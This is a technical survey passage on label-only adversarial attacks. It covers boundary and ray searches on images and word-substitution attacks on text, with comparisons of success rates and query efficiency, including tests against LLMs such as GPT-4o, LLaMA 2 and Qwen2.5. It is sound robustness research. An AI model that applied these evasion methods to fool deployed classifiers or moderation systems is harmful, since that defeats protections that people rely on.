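Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT look for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, instead of moving an image along the boundary. Cheng and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 with the attack Opt. For a direction θ from the original x, let f(θ) be the distance at which the label flips:

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

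In a targeted attack, it must get the target label. The attack then searches for the direction that minimises f. In the two-pixel example, the original is at (0, 0) and the model is wrong whenever the second value is above 3. The direction (4, 3) gives f = 5, (1, 1) gives 4.24, and (0, 1) gives the minimum, 3.

The model's label changes abruptly, but f usually changes gradually with the direction, so the attacker can minimise f with standard methods. This can work even if the model's score changes in jumps, as it does for boosted decision trees. Opt found small adversarial changes for these models within 30,000 queries.

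### One distance, or one sign

Computing each value of f requires a binary search. For a new direction, Opt steps outward until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the last interval. For a direction close to one already measured, it starts at the old distance and moves 1% at a time until two consecutive points lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If the old distance was 5, the interval between those points is 0.05 long, and nine halvings reduce it to 0.0001. The whole measurement then takes about 11 queries.

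Opt needs this precision because it estimates the slope of f from the difference between its values in two nearly identical directions. It averages 20 such estimates per round, which takes over 200 queries.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduced each comparison to one query. The attack tests a point in the new direction at the old distance. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary must be nearer in the new direction. At a distance of 5, the direction (1, 1) leads to (3.54, 3.54), which the model misclassifies, so this ray is shorter than the one through (4, 3). The direction (5, 3) leads to (4.29, 2.57), which the model classifies correctly, so that ray is longer. The attacker learns the sign of the change in f but not its size.

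Sign-OPT adds up 200 random directions with these signs, much as HopSkipJump does with its probes. But Sign-OPT's probes all lie at the same distance from the original image, while HopSkipJump's surround the current image. The table gives average L2 distortions for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. "Biased Boundary Attack" is Brunner and colleagues' version without a surrogate model.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
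|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.6 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 16.7 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Opt | 83.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The biased attack led at first but then almost stopped improving. In a separate comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with slightly less distortion.

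### Flipping signs in blocks

RayS, by Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, is an untargeted attack for the L-infinity norm. Like Moon and colleagues' block search, it changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a pattern of plus and minus signs. It works as follows:

1. Start with a plus sign for every value.
2. Flip the signs in one block and query the new direction at the best distance found so far.
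3. If the label is correct, discard the flip. If it is wrong, keep the flip and run a binary search for the new, shorter distance.
4. After trying every block, split the pattern into twice as many blocks and repeat.

Most flips fail, and each failure takes only one query. Suppose a linear model has three inputs with weights 2, 1 and −1, and its score must rise by 0.4 to change the label. With three plus signs, the score rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.2 away. Flipping the third sign raises that rate to 4 and halves the distance to 0.1. The best pattern always matches the signs of the weights, or of the gradient if the model is non-linear.

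On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images, Sign-OPT on 36.0% and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. RayS used a median of 296 queries. The stages with up to 128 blocks include 255 flips, so a typical attack finished before the blocks became smaller than 588 values. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded almost as often as RayS (99.7% against 99.8%) but needed a median of 714 queries against 344. The large gap on ImageNet is therefore probably due to how much the blocks help in high dimensions.

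Liu and colleagues argue that RayS gradually recovers the gradient's signs, but that errors in choosing blocks limit how well it does so. If a block contains values with opposite gradient signs, flipping it helps some and harms others, and the effects cancel out. RayS makes this more likely because it divides the image into equal runs of values without regard to its content.

One of their theorems gives how many random sign patterns should be enough to include one with a chosen cosine to the gradient. For a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with a 50% chance of success, the formula gives about 15 trillion patterns even with its most favourable constant. As stated, the theorem can't hold for every gradient, because a gradient concentrated in a single pixel value has a cosine of only 0.018 with any sign pattern. It also describes independent random patterns, whereas RayS builds each pattern from the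 best one so far.

Their attack doesn't depend on that theorem. It uses the original image's frequency content to choose a starting pattern without any queries, then keeps coherent regions of the pattern together when it flips signs. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, especially at low query budgets.

The baseline ADBA saves queries in another way. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and, if both flips work, shrinks the distance until one fails. It can then choose between them without measuring either distance exactly.

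### Momentum

Sign-OPT takes each step from the latest gradient estimate alone. ARS-OPT also uses the general direction of earlier steps, in three moves per round:

1. Mix the current direction θ with a momentum direction m to get a look-ahead direction.
2. Estimate the gradient of f at the look-ahead direction from sign probes, and measure the slope of f along that estimate.
3. Use the result to update both θ and m.

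The update to m first scales up the estimate, because a direction from random probes captures only a small part of the gradient. The scaling factor is the inverse of the expected squared cosine, or about 2,350 for 100 probes on a 224-by-224 image.

Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between f and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T² over T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealised version of the attack and assumes that f is smooth and convex. Convexity implies that the value of f halfway between two directions is at most the average of its values at those directions.

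But f isn't convex even when the boundary is flat. In the two-pixel example, f is 3 at (0, 1) and 5 at (4, 3). If f were convex, it would be at most 4 at the midpoint, (2, 2), but it is 4.24. In general, because f depends on the direction of θ but not its length, it can be convex only if it is constant.

Even if f were convex, the bound would be weak at realistic query budgets. On a 224-by-224 image, it guarantees halving the gap only after about 470,000 queries, because each probe gives little information about the gradient. The theorem is therefore a reason to try momentum, but not evidence that it works. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT's mean distortion was about a quarter lower than Sign-OPT's against a Swin Transformer but slightly higher against Inception-v4 (9.30 compared with 8.79).

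### A complete move in one plane

SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random direction v at right angles to the line from the original to the current image, and searches only the plane that contains both. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, its nearest point to the original is where a line from the original meets it at a right angle. That point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. SurFree therefore tests points on the circle,

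x + d cos θ (u cos θ + v sin θ),

where d is the current distance, u is the unit vector toward the current image and θ is the angle away from u.

In the two-pixel example, the current image is at (4, 3), so d = 5, u = (0.8, 0.6) and v can be (−0.6, 0.8). The attack tries large angles first, on alternate sides, until the label is wrong. Then it runs a binary search. Suppose it starts at 60 degrees and next tries 40:

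| Angle | Point tested | Distance from original | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | (−0.30, 2.48) | 2.50 | correct |
| −60° | (2.30, −0.98) | 2.50 | correct |
| 40° | (0.87, 3.73) | 3.83 | wrong |
| 50° | (0.18, 3.21) | 3.21 | wrong |
| 55° | (−0.09, 2.87) | 2.87 | correct |
| 52.5° | (0.03, 3.04) | 3.04 | wrong |

Six queries reduce the distance from 5 to 3.04, and the minimum is 3.

With only two pixel values, there is one plane to search. On a real image with n pixel values, a random plane contains very little of the gradient. Each plane adds an average of 1/n to the squared cosine, by the flat-boundary calculation in the previous section, while each HopSkipJump probe adds about 0.64/n. A plane takes several queries, so SurFree shouldn't gain more per query on a flat boundary. Its advantage more likely comes from using low-frequency directions and from being able to improve the image after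 every plane instead of waiting for 100 probes.

That would fit the results. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that SurFree's distortion falls faster than that of QEBA and GeoDA (which estimates a flat approximation to the boundary), mainly in the first 750 queries. In Xu and colleagues' untargeted tests on the Swin Transformer, SurFree was ahead of HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries (34.3 against 45.9) but behind at 10,000 (13.1 against 10.6).

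*Triangle Attack* also works in random planes but can leave the circle. The original, the current image and the next candidate form a triangle. If β is the angle at the original and α the angle at the candidate, the law of sines gives the new distance as

d sin(α + β) / sin α.

The new distance is smaller than d when β + 2α is more than 180°. With α = 90°, the candidates are exactly the points on SurFree's circle. At β = 50° in the example, an α of 80° gives a candidate at distance 3.89, which is safely adversarial, while an α of 100° gives one at 2.54, which is too close to the original to fool the model. The attack raises α after a success and lowers it by a smaller amount after a failure.

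Triangle Attack chooses its planes from the lowest 10% of frequencies, and did very poorly in tests on the full set of pixel values. If the smallest allowed β fails on both sides, the attack abandons the plane after two queries. The paper reports a much higher success rate than earlier attacks within 1,000 queries on ImageNet. Later tests by Duwe and colleagues partly support this. Triangle Attack had the lowest distortion on two ResNets up to about 3,000 queries, but other attacks had lower distortion after that.

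### A better path along an estimated normal

Like HopSkipJump, several attacks still estimate the boundary's normal (the direction at right angles to it) from random probes, but they use the estimate differently.

Tangent Attack (2021) draws a half-sphere around the current image on the adversarial side of the boundary, and moves to the point where a line from the original just touches it. In the two-pixel example, if the attacker knows the true normal and the radius is 1, HopSkipJump would step up from (4, 3) to (4, 4), and the line back to the original would cross the boundary at a distance of 4.24. The tangent point is (3.25, 3.66), and the line from there crosses at 4.01, so the attack gets closer to the original without extra probes.

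CGBA uses the estimated normal to choose a plane and then, like SurFree, runs a binary search along a semicircle in that plane. It therefore doesn't need a step length, but a sharply curved boundary can disrupt the search. CGBA-H is a version designed for such boundaries. Duwe and colleagues used only CGBA-H because the standard version failed in most cases. On ImageNet, CGBA-H's average distortion over 30,000 queries was roughly 3.4 on a vision transformer, about half that of the next best attack, but 12.6 on a ResNet-50, where HopSkipJump averaged 4.1.

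*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2025) mixes the current direction with the normal, with weight k on the normal. As k increases from zero, the distance to the boundary first falls and then, if the boundary curves away, rises again. A binary search finds the weight at which the distance returns to its original value, and the attack uses two-thirds of that weight. If the distance fell and rose symmetrically, the best choice would be half that weight, so the two-thirds rule is an empirical finding about how boundaries curve. The attack also tries to detect and escape local optima. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks on most of the models they tested, across five image datasets.

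### Starting a targeted attack closer

These methods improve a direction the attacker already has. In a targeted attack, starting from a poor image can use up much of a small query budget.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents TEA, an attack that starts from an image of the target class and blends it toward the original everywhere except around the target image's edges. The idea is that the model relies on those edges to recognise the class. Once the blended image loses the target label, TEA applies the same kind of blending to small random patches. After 25 failures in a row, it passes the image to CGBA-H.

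Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images on four networks. TEA took an average of 251 queries to reduce the L2 distance to the original by 60%, while the next fastest attack, AHA, took 845. After 500 queries on a ResNet-50, TEA's median distortion was 46.8, compared with 68.7 for AHA. TEA's distortion is still a change of about 31 levels out of 255 per pixel value, so TEA mainly provides a better starting point.

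The advantage fades as the attacks continue. By 5,000 queries on the ResNet-50, TEA followed by CGBA-H was level with AHA (18.3 against 18.4). By 20,000, it was only slightly ahead of CGBA-H alone (4.0 against 4.2), and slightly behind on two of the other networks. The paper's comparison with HopSkipJump is less reliable. It gives HopSkipJump a median of 79.6 after 20,000 queries, about seven times what Chen and colleagues measured on the same type of network, which suggests a problem with the later run.

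GuidedRay, by Yuan and colleagues, adapts RayS to targeted attacks. It alters an image of the target class by rotating it, cropping it, recolouring it or adding noise, then converts the difference between the altered image and the image being attacked into a sign pattern. It uses one query to test whether the pattern reaches the target class at the same distance as the altered image. It repeats this until a pattern works, then improves that pattern with RayS.

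Variety matters because similar patterns tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, the most varied sets of 200 patterns included a working one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the least varied, although individual patterns worked about equally often in both. The table compares the success rates of GuidedRay and the best other attack at each budget. The L-infinity limit was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 0.2 on ImageNet, where a change of that size is plainly visible.

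| Dataset | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | Best other | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 14.1% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 24.6% | 18.3% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

RayS without this starting method never succeeded on ImageNet. GuidedRay's lead over rival attacks was much smaller than its gain from extra target-class images. Its success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one image to 77.4% with 30. Yuan and colleagues gave the other attacks only one image, so it isn't clear how much of that gain is specific to GuidedRay.

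### An evolution strategy

DACES starts from the original image, unlike most label-only image attacks. It draws 23 random changes at a time from a normal distribution centred on zero, and widens the distribution until one of them fools the model. It then ranks the changes by size, with a heavy penalty for any known not to fool the model, and shifts the distribution toward the better-ranked half. Repeating this moves the distribution toward small adversarial changes. On ImageNet, the better of its two versions draws coarse patterns and enlarges them into blocks of uniform colour.

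While the population is far from the boundary, the attack queries only the smallest of the 23 changes each round and assumes that the others also fool the model. Once the smallest change fails to fool the model, the attack queries about six per round, and near the boundary it queries all 23. This allows 80% more rounds than querying all 23 every round with the same query budget.

Averaged over seven ImageNet networks and 30,000 queries, the distortion was about 4.9 for DACES and 6.2 for HopSkipJump. On CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump and CGBA did better than DACES on average. DACES also succeeds on different images from the other attacks. Taking the best result from any attack for each ImageNet image gave an average distortion of 1.44, which rose to 2.26 without DACES.

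On a GPU, DACES took 25 seconds per ImageNet image, CGBA took 75, Triangle Attack took 126, and a simpler evolution strategy that tests one new image at a time took 301. On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA both took about 24 seconds. These differences matter to a tester with a local copy of the model, but they could disappear against an online service that limits the query rate. At Google's 2019 limit, 30,000 queries would take about 17 minutes with any of these attacks.

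## Label-only search over text

HopSkipJump and beam search cannot be applied directly to text when the model returns only labels. HopSkipJump uses a binary search between two inputs, but no sentence lies halfway between "a funny film" and "an odd film". Beam search needs scores to rank candidates, which labels alone do not provide. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them also fails, because deleting one word rarely changes the label.

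Most label-only attacks on text replace words until the label flips, then undo as many of the changes as they can. LimeAttack instead searches outward from the original text and estimates from labels which words matter.

### Putting the original words back

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, adapted the inward approach to text in three stages:

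1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label flips. Give up if 30% of the words have changed. Each word has up to 50 synonyms, all the same part of speech.
2. Put each original word back separately and note which ones leave the label wrong. Then restore those words together, starting with the ones that bring the text closest in meaning to the original, and stop before the label becomes correct.
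3. Use a genetic algorithm to replace the remaining substitutes with closer synonyms and to mix the resulting texts.

The attack ranks candidates by how close they are to the original text, so it doesn't need the model's scores. A sentence encoder on the attacker's own computer measures this closeness without querying the model, and the attack uses the model's label only to check whether a candidate is acceptable.

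Suppose a classifier labels "This quiet drama feels wonderfully honest" as positive. The labels below are invented, and the example ignores the 30% limit, which would allow only one of the six words to change.

| Query | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This quiet play feels wonderfully honest | positive |
| 2 | This silent play feels wonderfully honest | positive |
| 3 | This silent play seems wonderfully honest | positive |
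| 4 | This silent play seems wonderfully blunt | negative |
| 5 | This silent drama seems wonderfully blunt | negative |
| 6 | This quiet play seems wonderfully blunt | negative |
| 7 | This silent play feels wonderfully blunt | negative |
| 8 | This quiet drama seems wonderfully blunt | negative |
| 9 | This quiet drama feels wonderfully blunt | positive |
| 10 | This quiet drama seems wonderfully honest | positive |
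| 11 | This quiet drama seems wonderfully frank | negative |
| 12 | This quiet drama seems wonderfully candid | positive |
| 13 | This quiet drama feels wonderfully frank | negative |

The first four queries find a working adversarial example. Queries 5 to 7 restore "drama", "quiet" and "feels" separately. Restoring "honest" would give the text from query 3, so it needs no new query. Query 8 restores "quiet" and "drama" together. Query 9 also restores "feels" and gets the correct label, so the attack keeps "seems". The last four queries try other words in the two positions that are still changed. "Frank" is closer to "honest" than "blunt" is, and it also lets the attack restore "feels". One word out of six remains changed after 13 queries. Testing 50 synonyms for "honest" instead of three would take about 50 queries.

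An attacker could restore the original words in a fixed order and use binary search to find a point where the label changes, because the fully changed text and the original have different labels. With 40 changed words, this would take six queries. But the search would find only one such point for that one order, and words later in the order would stay changed even if they had no effect on the label.

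Maheshwary and colleagues' attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90% to 1.1% and changed 3.1% of the words on average. TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, reduced it to 13.6% and changed 6.1%. The label-only attack's first stage alone changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring words in the second stage cut this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm cut it to 3.1%.

The genetic stage keeps 30 texts and runs for up to 100 generations. Testing all the synonyms for one word in each text would take about 1,500 queries per generation. *TextHoaxer* criticises genetic search for producing poor adversarial examples when queries are limited, and instead optimises a matrix of changes to the word vectors.

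*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restores words more thoroughly. After each restoration, it ranks the remaining original words again, and it stops when no more can be restored. For n changed words, this takes between n and n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 40 to 820 for 40 words. The attack then samples a few synonyms for each word that is still changed and uses word vectors to choose a better one. With 1,000 queries per text against BERT on news articles, it changed 11.0% of the words, compared with 17.8% for the genetic attack.

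### HopSkipJump's estimate with words as probes

Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *LeapAttack*, carried HopSkipJump's gradient estimate over to text. For each changed word, their attack samples k synonyms and queries the model with each one. It records μ = +1 if the text still fools the model and −1 if it doesn't. If d is the difference between the synonym's word vector and the current word's, the estimate is

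(1/(k − 1)) Σ (μ − μ̄) d,

where μ̄ is the average label. This is HopSkipJump's baseline-corrected formula with differences between words in place of random directions. The attack then picks the synonym that lies most nearly in the estimated direction.

HopSkipJump can shorten its probes until the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, but a text attack can't do the same because the distance between a word and its synonym is fixed. Each changed word also needs its own estimate, so a round takes 75 queries for 15 changed words with five synonyms each. If all five labels for a word agree, its estimate is zero.

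LeapAttack's advantage over the genetic attack depends on the query budget. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 1,000 queries against BERT on the short MR film reviews, LeapAttack changed 14.6% of the words and the genetic attack 14.5%. With 150 queries, *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.7% for LeapAttack and 24.1% for the genetic attack. LeapAttack's gradient estimate seems to help mainly when the genetic algorithm has too few queries to work properly.

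### Learning from failed substitutions

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a table of weights to record what each query shows about the words. The table has an entry for every original word and each of its four allowed synonyms, and all entries start at zero.

After finding a first adversarial text, the attack repeatedly selects up to five changed words, favouring positions with low total weight. It replaces each one with the original word or another synonym, then queries the model once. If the model still misclassifies the text, each new word's weight rises by 0.5 and each old word's weight falls by 1, so the position's total falls. If the correct label returns, the attack discards the changes and reverses the signs of these weight updates.

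Suppose the attack tries replacing "blunt" with the original word, "honest", and the label becomes correct. "Honest" loses 0.5 and "blunt" gains 1, so the position's total rises to 0.5. The chance of picking a position is proportional to 1 − σ(total), where σ is the sigmoid function. This value falls from 0.50 to 0.38, so the attack is less likely to change this position again. However, when TextHacker changes several words at once, they all get the same adjustment, even if only one affected the label.

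Small changes can leave the search at a local optimum, so TextHacker alternates this local search with recombination, which combines two adversarial texts by using the weights to choose each word from one or the other. It keeps the four texts that change the fewest words.

With 2,000 queries per text against BERT on IMDB, TextHacker succeeded 81.5% of the time and changed 3.4% of the words. The genetic attack succeeded 77.0% of the time and changed 4.8%. Without its table of word importance, TextHacker still succeeded 79.6% of the time but changed 6.2% of the words. The table therefore helped mostly with restoring less important words to the originals.

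### LimeAttack's outward search

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, rank the words before changing any of them. For a text of n words, their attack makes n copies with random words masked and queries the model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present:

g = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. The coefficient θᵢ serves as the word's importance. This method, called LIME, was designed to explain a classifier's decisions. Here the fit is rough, because it has n + 1 coefficients and only n labels. If no masked copy changes the label, the fit can't distinguish the words at all.

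The attack then goes through the words in order of importance and tries up to 50 synonyms for each in every text in the beam. If any new text fools the model, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it has no model scores to guide which texts it keeps, so it fills a third of the beam with the texts most similar to the original, a third with the least similar, and a third at random.

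Similarity is a poor substitute for a score. With a budget of 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, keeping only the least similar texts gave a success rate of 31.5%, keeping only the most similar gave 35.8%, and keeping a mixture of both gave 39.3%. Changing words in random order instead of ranked order made a larger difference, reducing the success rate to 30.1%.

Zhu and colleagues found that widening the beam first raised the success rate and then lowered it, because the extra queries used up the budget. They chose a width of 10. For example, with a 20-word text and a budget of 1,000 queries, ranking the words takes 20 queries and searching the first word takes up to 50. A beam of width 10 then needs up to 500 queries per word, so it can finish the second word and most of the third. A beam of width 30 needs up to 1,500 and can't finish the second. Keeping only one text needs up to 50 queries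 per word, which is few enough to reach nearly every word, but the attack then tries few combinations.

The main LimeAttack tests allowed only 100 queries and required the attack to change less than 10% of the words. On MR, LimeAttack succeeded against BERT 29.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best inward attack, at 27.0%. An average MR review has 18 words, so the 10% limit allowed only one word to change. These results are therefore better evidence for LimeAttack's word ranking than for its beam search.

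### Success rates depend on the rules

The attacks' own papers give very different success rates against BERT on MR:

| Attack | Query limit | Words it may change | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2020) | 100 generations | 25% | about 91% | 10.7% |
| TextHacker (2022) | 2,000 | 25% | 73.1% | 11.4% |
| LimeAttack (2023) | 100 | under 10% | 29.2% | 5.9% |
| HQA-Attack (2024) | 1,000 | no limit | about 99% | 11.1% |
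| LBA (2026) | 50 | no limit | 90.7% | 14.0% |

LBA had a higher success rate than TextHacker with a fortieth of the queries, but this doesn't show that it searches better. With no limit on changed words, an inward attack succeeds as soon as its random replacements flip the label. Guo and colleagues started every inward attack the same way, so all had the same success rate and only the quality of their examples differed. The success rate also depends on the number of synonyms available for each word. Under TextHacker's rules, with four synonyms per word, the genetic attack's success rate was 65.8%.

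LBA tries to save queries by screening candidates and querying the model only with those it accepts. It repeatedly replaces one of the changed words at random, then accepts the new text with a probability that depends on its similarity, grammar and fluency, and on how often changes at that position have fooled the model before. With 50 queries on MR, it changed 14.0% of the words, while the next best inward attack changed 21.6%.

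However, many of these texts no longer had their original meaning. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label LBA's MR examples, it gave the original label to only 66.2% of them, compared with 91.5% accuracy on the unchanged reviews. On long IMDB reviews, where LBA had 400 queries, the figures were 91.9% and 93.3%.

A larger query budget may help to preserve meaning. When Guo and colleagues allowed HQA-Attack 100 queries, volunteers gave the original label to 65.2% of its MR examples. In Liu and colleagues' own test, apparently with 1,000 queries, volunteers did so for 87.4%. The comparison is rough because the tests used different volunteers and only 50 reviews each.

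### Tests on language models

In 2023, LimeAttack succeeded on 25% of 100 MR reviews against ChatGPT and 61% against GPT-3, with 100 queries per review. Guo and colleagues allowed only 50 queries but set no limit on changed words. In their tests, LBA succeeded 89.6% of the time against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against a GPT-4o model, where it changed almost a fifth of the words.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, compared seven label-only attacks on Qwen2.5, an open language model. They tested the model zero-shot (with only an instruction to classify the text) and after fine-tuning for the task. Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries and change at most 10% of the words. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks and for a chain of three attacks run in sequence.

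| Attack | SST-2, zero-shot | SST-2, fine-tuned | Yelp, zero-shot | Yelp, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2% | 22.9% | 38.3% | 16.2% |
| LeapAttack | 34.6% | 35.4% | 32.2% | 58.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5% | 37.5% | 16.1% | 61.3% |
| TextHacker | 17.1% | 18.7% | 13.4% | 32.0% |
| Chain | 48.7% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

LimeAttack did best of the four against the zero-shot model, but HQA-Attack did best after fine-tuning. Masking words may change a zero-shot model's answer more often, which would give LimeAttack's linear model more label changes to learn from, but this is a guess. A tester who ran only one of these attacks could easily misjudge which version of the model was more robust.

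The chain runs HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard (which uses other language models to pick important words) and finally TextHacker. All three share the 1,000 queries, and each starts again from the original text. The chain does only slightly better than the best single attack, but the attacker doesn't need to know which attack suits the model.

The order of the attacks also matters. On long Yahoo questions, HQA-Attack on its own succeeded against the fine-tuned model 55.8% of the time, while a chain that ran VIWHard first and HQA-Attack second succeeded 27.3% of the time, presumably because VIWHard had used up most of the budget.

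With a language model, the attacker may still be able to get a score by asking the model how confident it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a word-substitution attack that uses the stated confidence as feedback, tracking its decline across substitutions until the answer changes. The attacker can then rank candidates before the label flips, as ordinary beam search requires.

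## How the query efficiency of the three families compares

A query count is only useful alongside what the attack achieved with those queries. Papers report this in three ways:

- Queries until the first success, which is how long the attack takes to find an input that meets its goal.
- Distortion at a fixed budget, usually as a mean or median over many originals.
- Success rate at a fixed budget, which is the share of originals for which the attack gets below a distortion limit in time.

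The first measure suits outward searches. An inward search starts from an input that already fools the model, so papers on these attacks instead count the queries needed to bring the distortion below a limit.

The three measures can rank the same attacks differently. In this invented example, two attacks get 5,000 queries for each of three images and succeed if they bring the distortion down to 3.

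| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, final distortion | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Attack A, queries to reach 3 | 2,000 | 2,500 | never |
| Attack B, final distortion | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Attack B, queries to reach 3 | 1,000 | never | never |

Attack A has a higher success rate than attack B, succeeding on two images rather than one. B has the lower mean distortion (3.5 against 4.7), but A has the lower median (1 against 4). If each failure counts as 5,000 queries, A uses fewer queries on average (3,167 against 3,667). B uses fewer per success (1,000 against an average of 2,250), but only because its figure leaves out the two images on which it failed.

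Xu and colleagues saw a similar result on a small scale when they attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They compared Prior-OPT with PARS-OPT, the version of ARS-OPT that uses surrogates, and gave each method two surrogates. After 4,000 queries, PARS-OPT had a lower mean distortion than Prior-OPT (12.25 against 12.66) but succeeded on five fewer images out of 1,000.

Average query counts can be very misleading when they leave out failed attacks. *Back in Black* lists untargeted results for Inception v3, an ImageNet network, under an L-infinity limit of 0.05. HopSkipJump averaged 652 queries and RayS averaged 748, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 23.7% of images and RayS on 98.9%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the limit Chen and Gu used when testing RayS on ResNet-50, the averages become about 7,800 for HopSkipJump and 850 for RayS.

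Success rates have a similar problem, because papers define success differently. *Back in Black* separates three possible requirements: a wrong label, a query limit and a distance limit. Two success rates are comparable only if both the requirements and the limits match. The Square Attack succeeded on 92.2% of images against Inception v3, while ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, reportedly succeeded on all of them but had no distance limit. Without a distance limit, the Boundary Attack would succeed on every image for which it found a starting point, because the starting point already has a wrong label.

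### What the families have in common

Beam search over words and HopSkipJump on images can both be measured in queries, but their query counts are not directly comparable. Each query returns a probability to the beam search but only a label to HopSkipJump. The attacks also measure the size of a perturbation differently. The beam search might end with 3% of the words changed and HopSkipJump with an L2 distortion of 0.84, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

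The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test of label-only text attacks on Qwen2.5. LimeAttack, which uses beam search, did better against the zero-shot model, while LeapAttack, which uses HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, did better against the fine-tuned one.

It is still possible to compare what each search needs and how its costs grow:

| | Uniform-cost search of a graph | Beam search over words | HopSkipJump on images |
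|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | labels (A* also needs the model's weights, or a surrogate) | scores | labels |
| Queries per step | one per input checked | up to beam width × unchanged words × substitutes | on CIFAR-10, 18 for the boundary search and about 100√t probes in round t |
| Growth | about five times as many for each further change, in the Twitter-bot graph | with the square of the number of words | probes in proportion to the number of pixel values, for an equally accurate estimate |
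| Small budget | nothing, unless an evasion is very close | often nothing | a working example, but perhaps a visible change |
| Large budget | the cheapest evasion | slightly more successes and fewer changed words | less distortion, down to a local optimum |
| Guarantee | lowest cost in the graph, or proof that no evasion exists there | none | convergence to a stationary point, if the attacker has the true gradient |

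With 500 queries, uniform-cost search can check all of the roughly 420 bot accounts within two changes of the original. Beam search with a width of four can finish one round and about a third of the next on a 20-word text with ten substitutes per word. HopSkipJump can finish three rounds on a CIFAR-10 image, including the last binary search.

The differences in growth matter more on larger problems. If the minimum-cost evasion is six changes away instead of four, uniform-cost search needs about 25 times as many queries. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. HopSkipJump uses the same number of probes on both, but it would need about 4,900 on ImageNet to match the accuracy that 100 give on CIFAR-10.

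These query requirements also explain why each family suits different problems. Graph search is practical when there are few possible changes, or when the tester owns the model and can query it freely. Word replacement creates too many combinations for graph search, but the attacker can still rank the candidates, as beam search requires. HopSkipJump suits images because its estimate requires tiny changes in any direction, which pixels allow.

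### Fifteen label-only attacks on the same images

Attacks in the boundary family and the ray searches are easier to compare, because they all try to reduce the same distance using the same feedback. Xu and colleagues compared ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT with 13 earlier label-only attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They attacked Inception-v4, using images of 299 by 299 pixels, and a Swin Transformer, using images of 224 by 224. In targeted attacks, the target was always the next class in ImageNet's numbering, and every attack started from the same image of that class.

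These are the mean L2 distortions for a selection of the attacks, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones:

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 13.82 | 23.15 | 13.06 | 18.73 |
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
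| AHA | 8.52 | 8.12 | 17.02 | 13.72 |
| CGBA-H | 4.10 | 11.56 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT in a subspace | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the source of the probes affected distortion more than the search rule did. QEBA, which is HopSkipJump with probes drawn from a subspace, had less than a third of HopSkipJump's distortion. Using a subspace reduced ARS-OPT's distortion by a factor of 2.4. The four attacks in the table that used neither a subspace nor a surrogate differed less, with distortions between 8.79 and 13.82.

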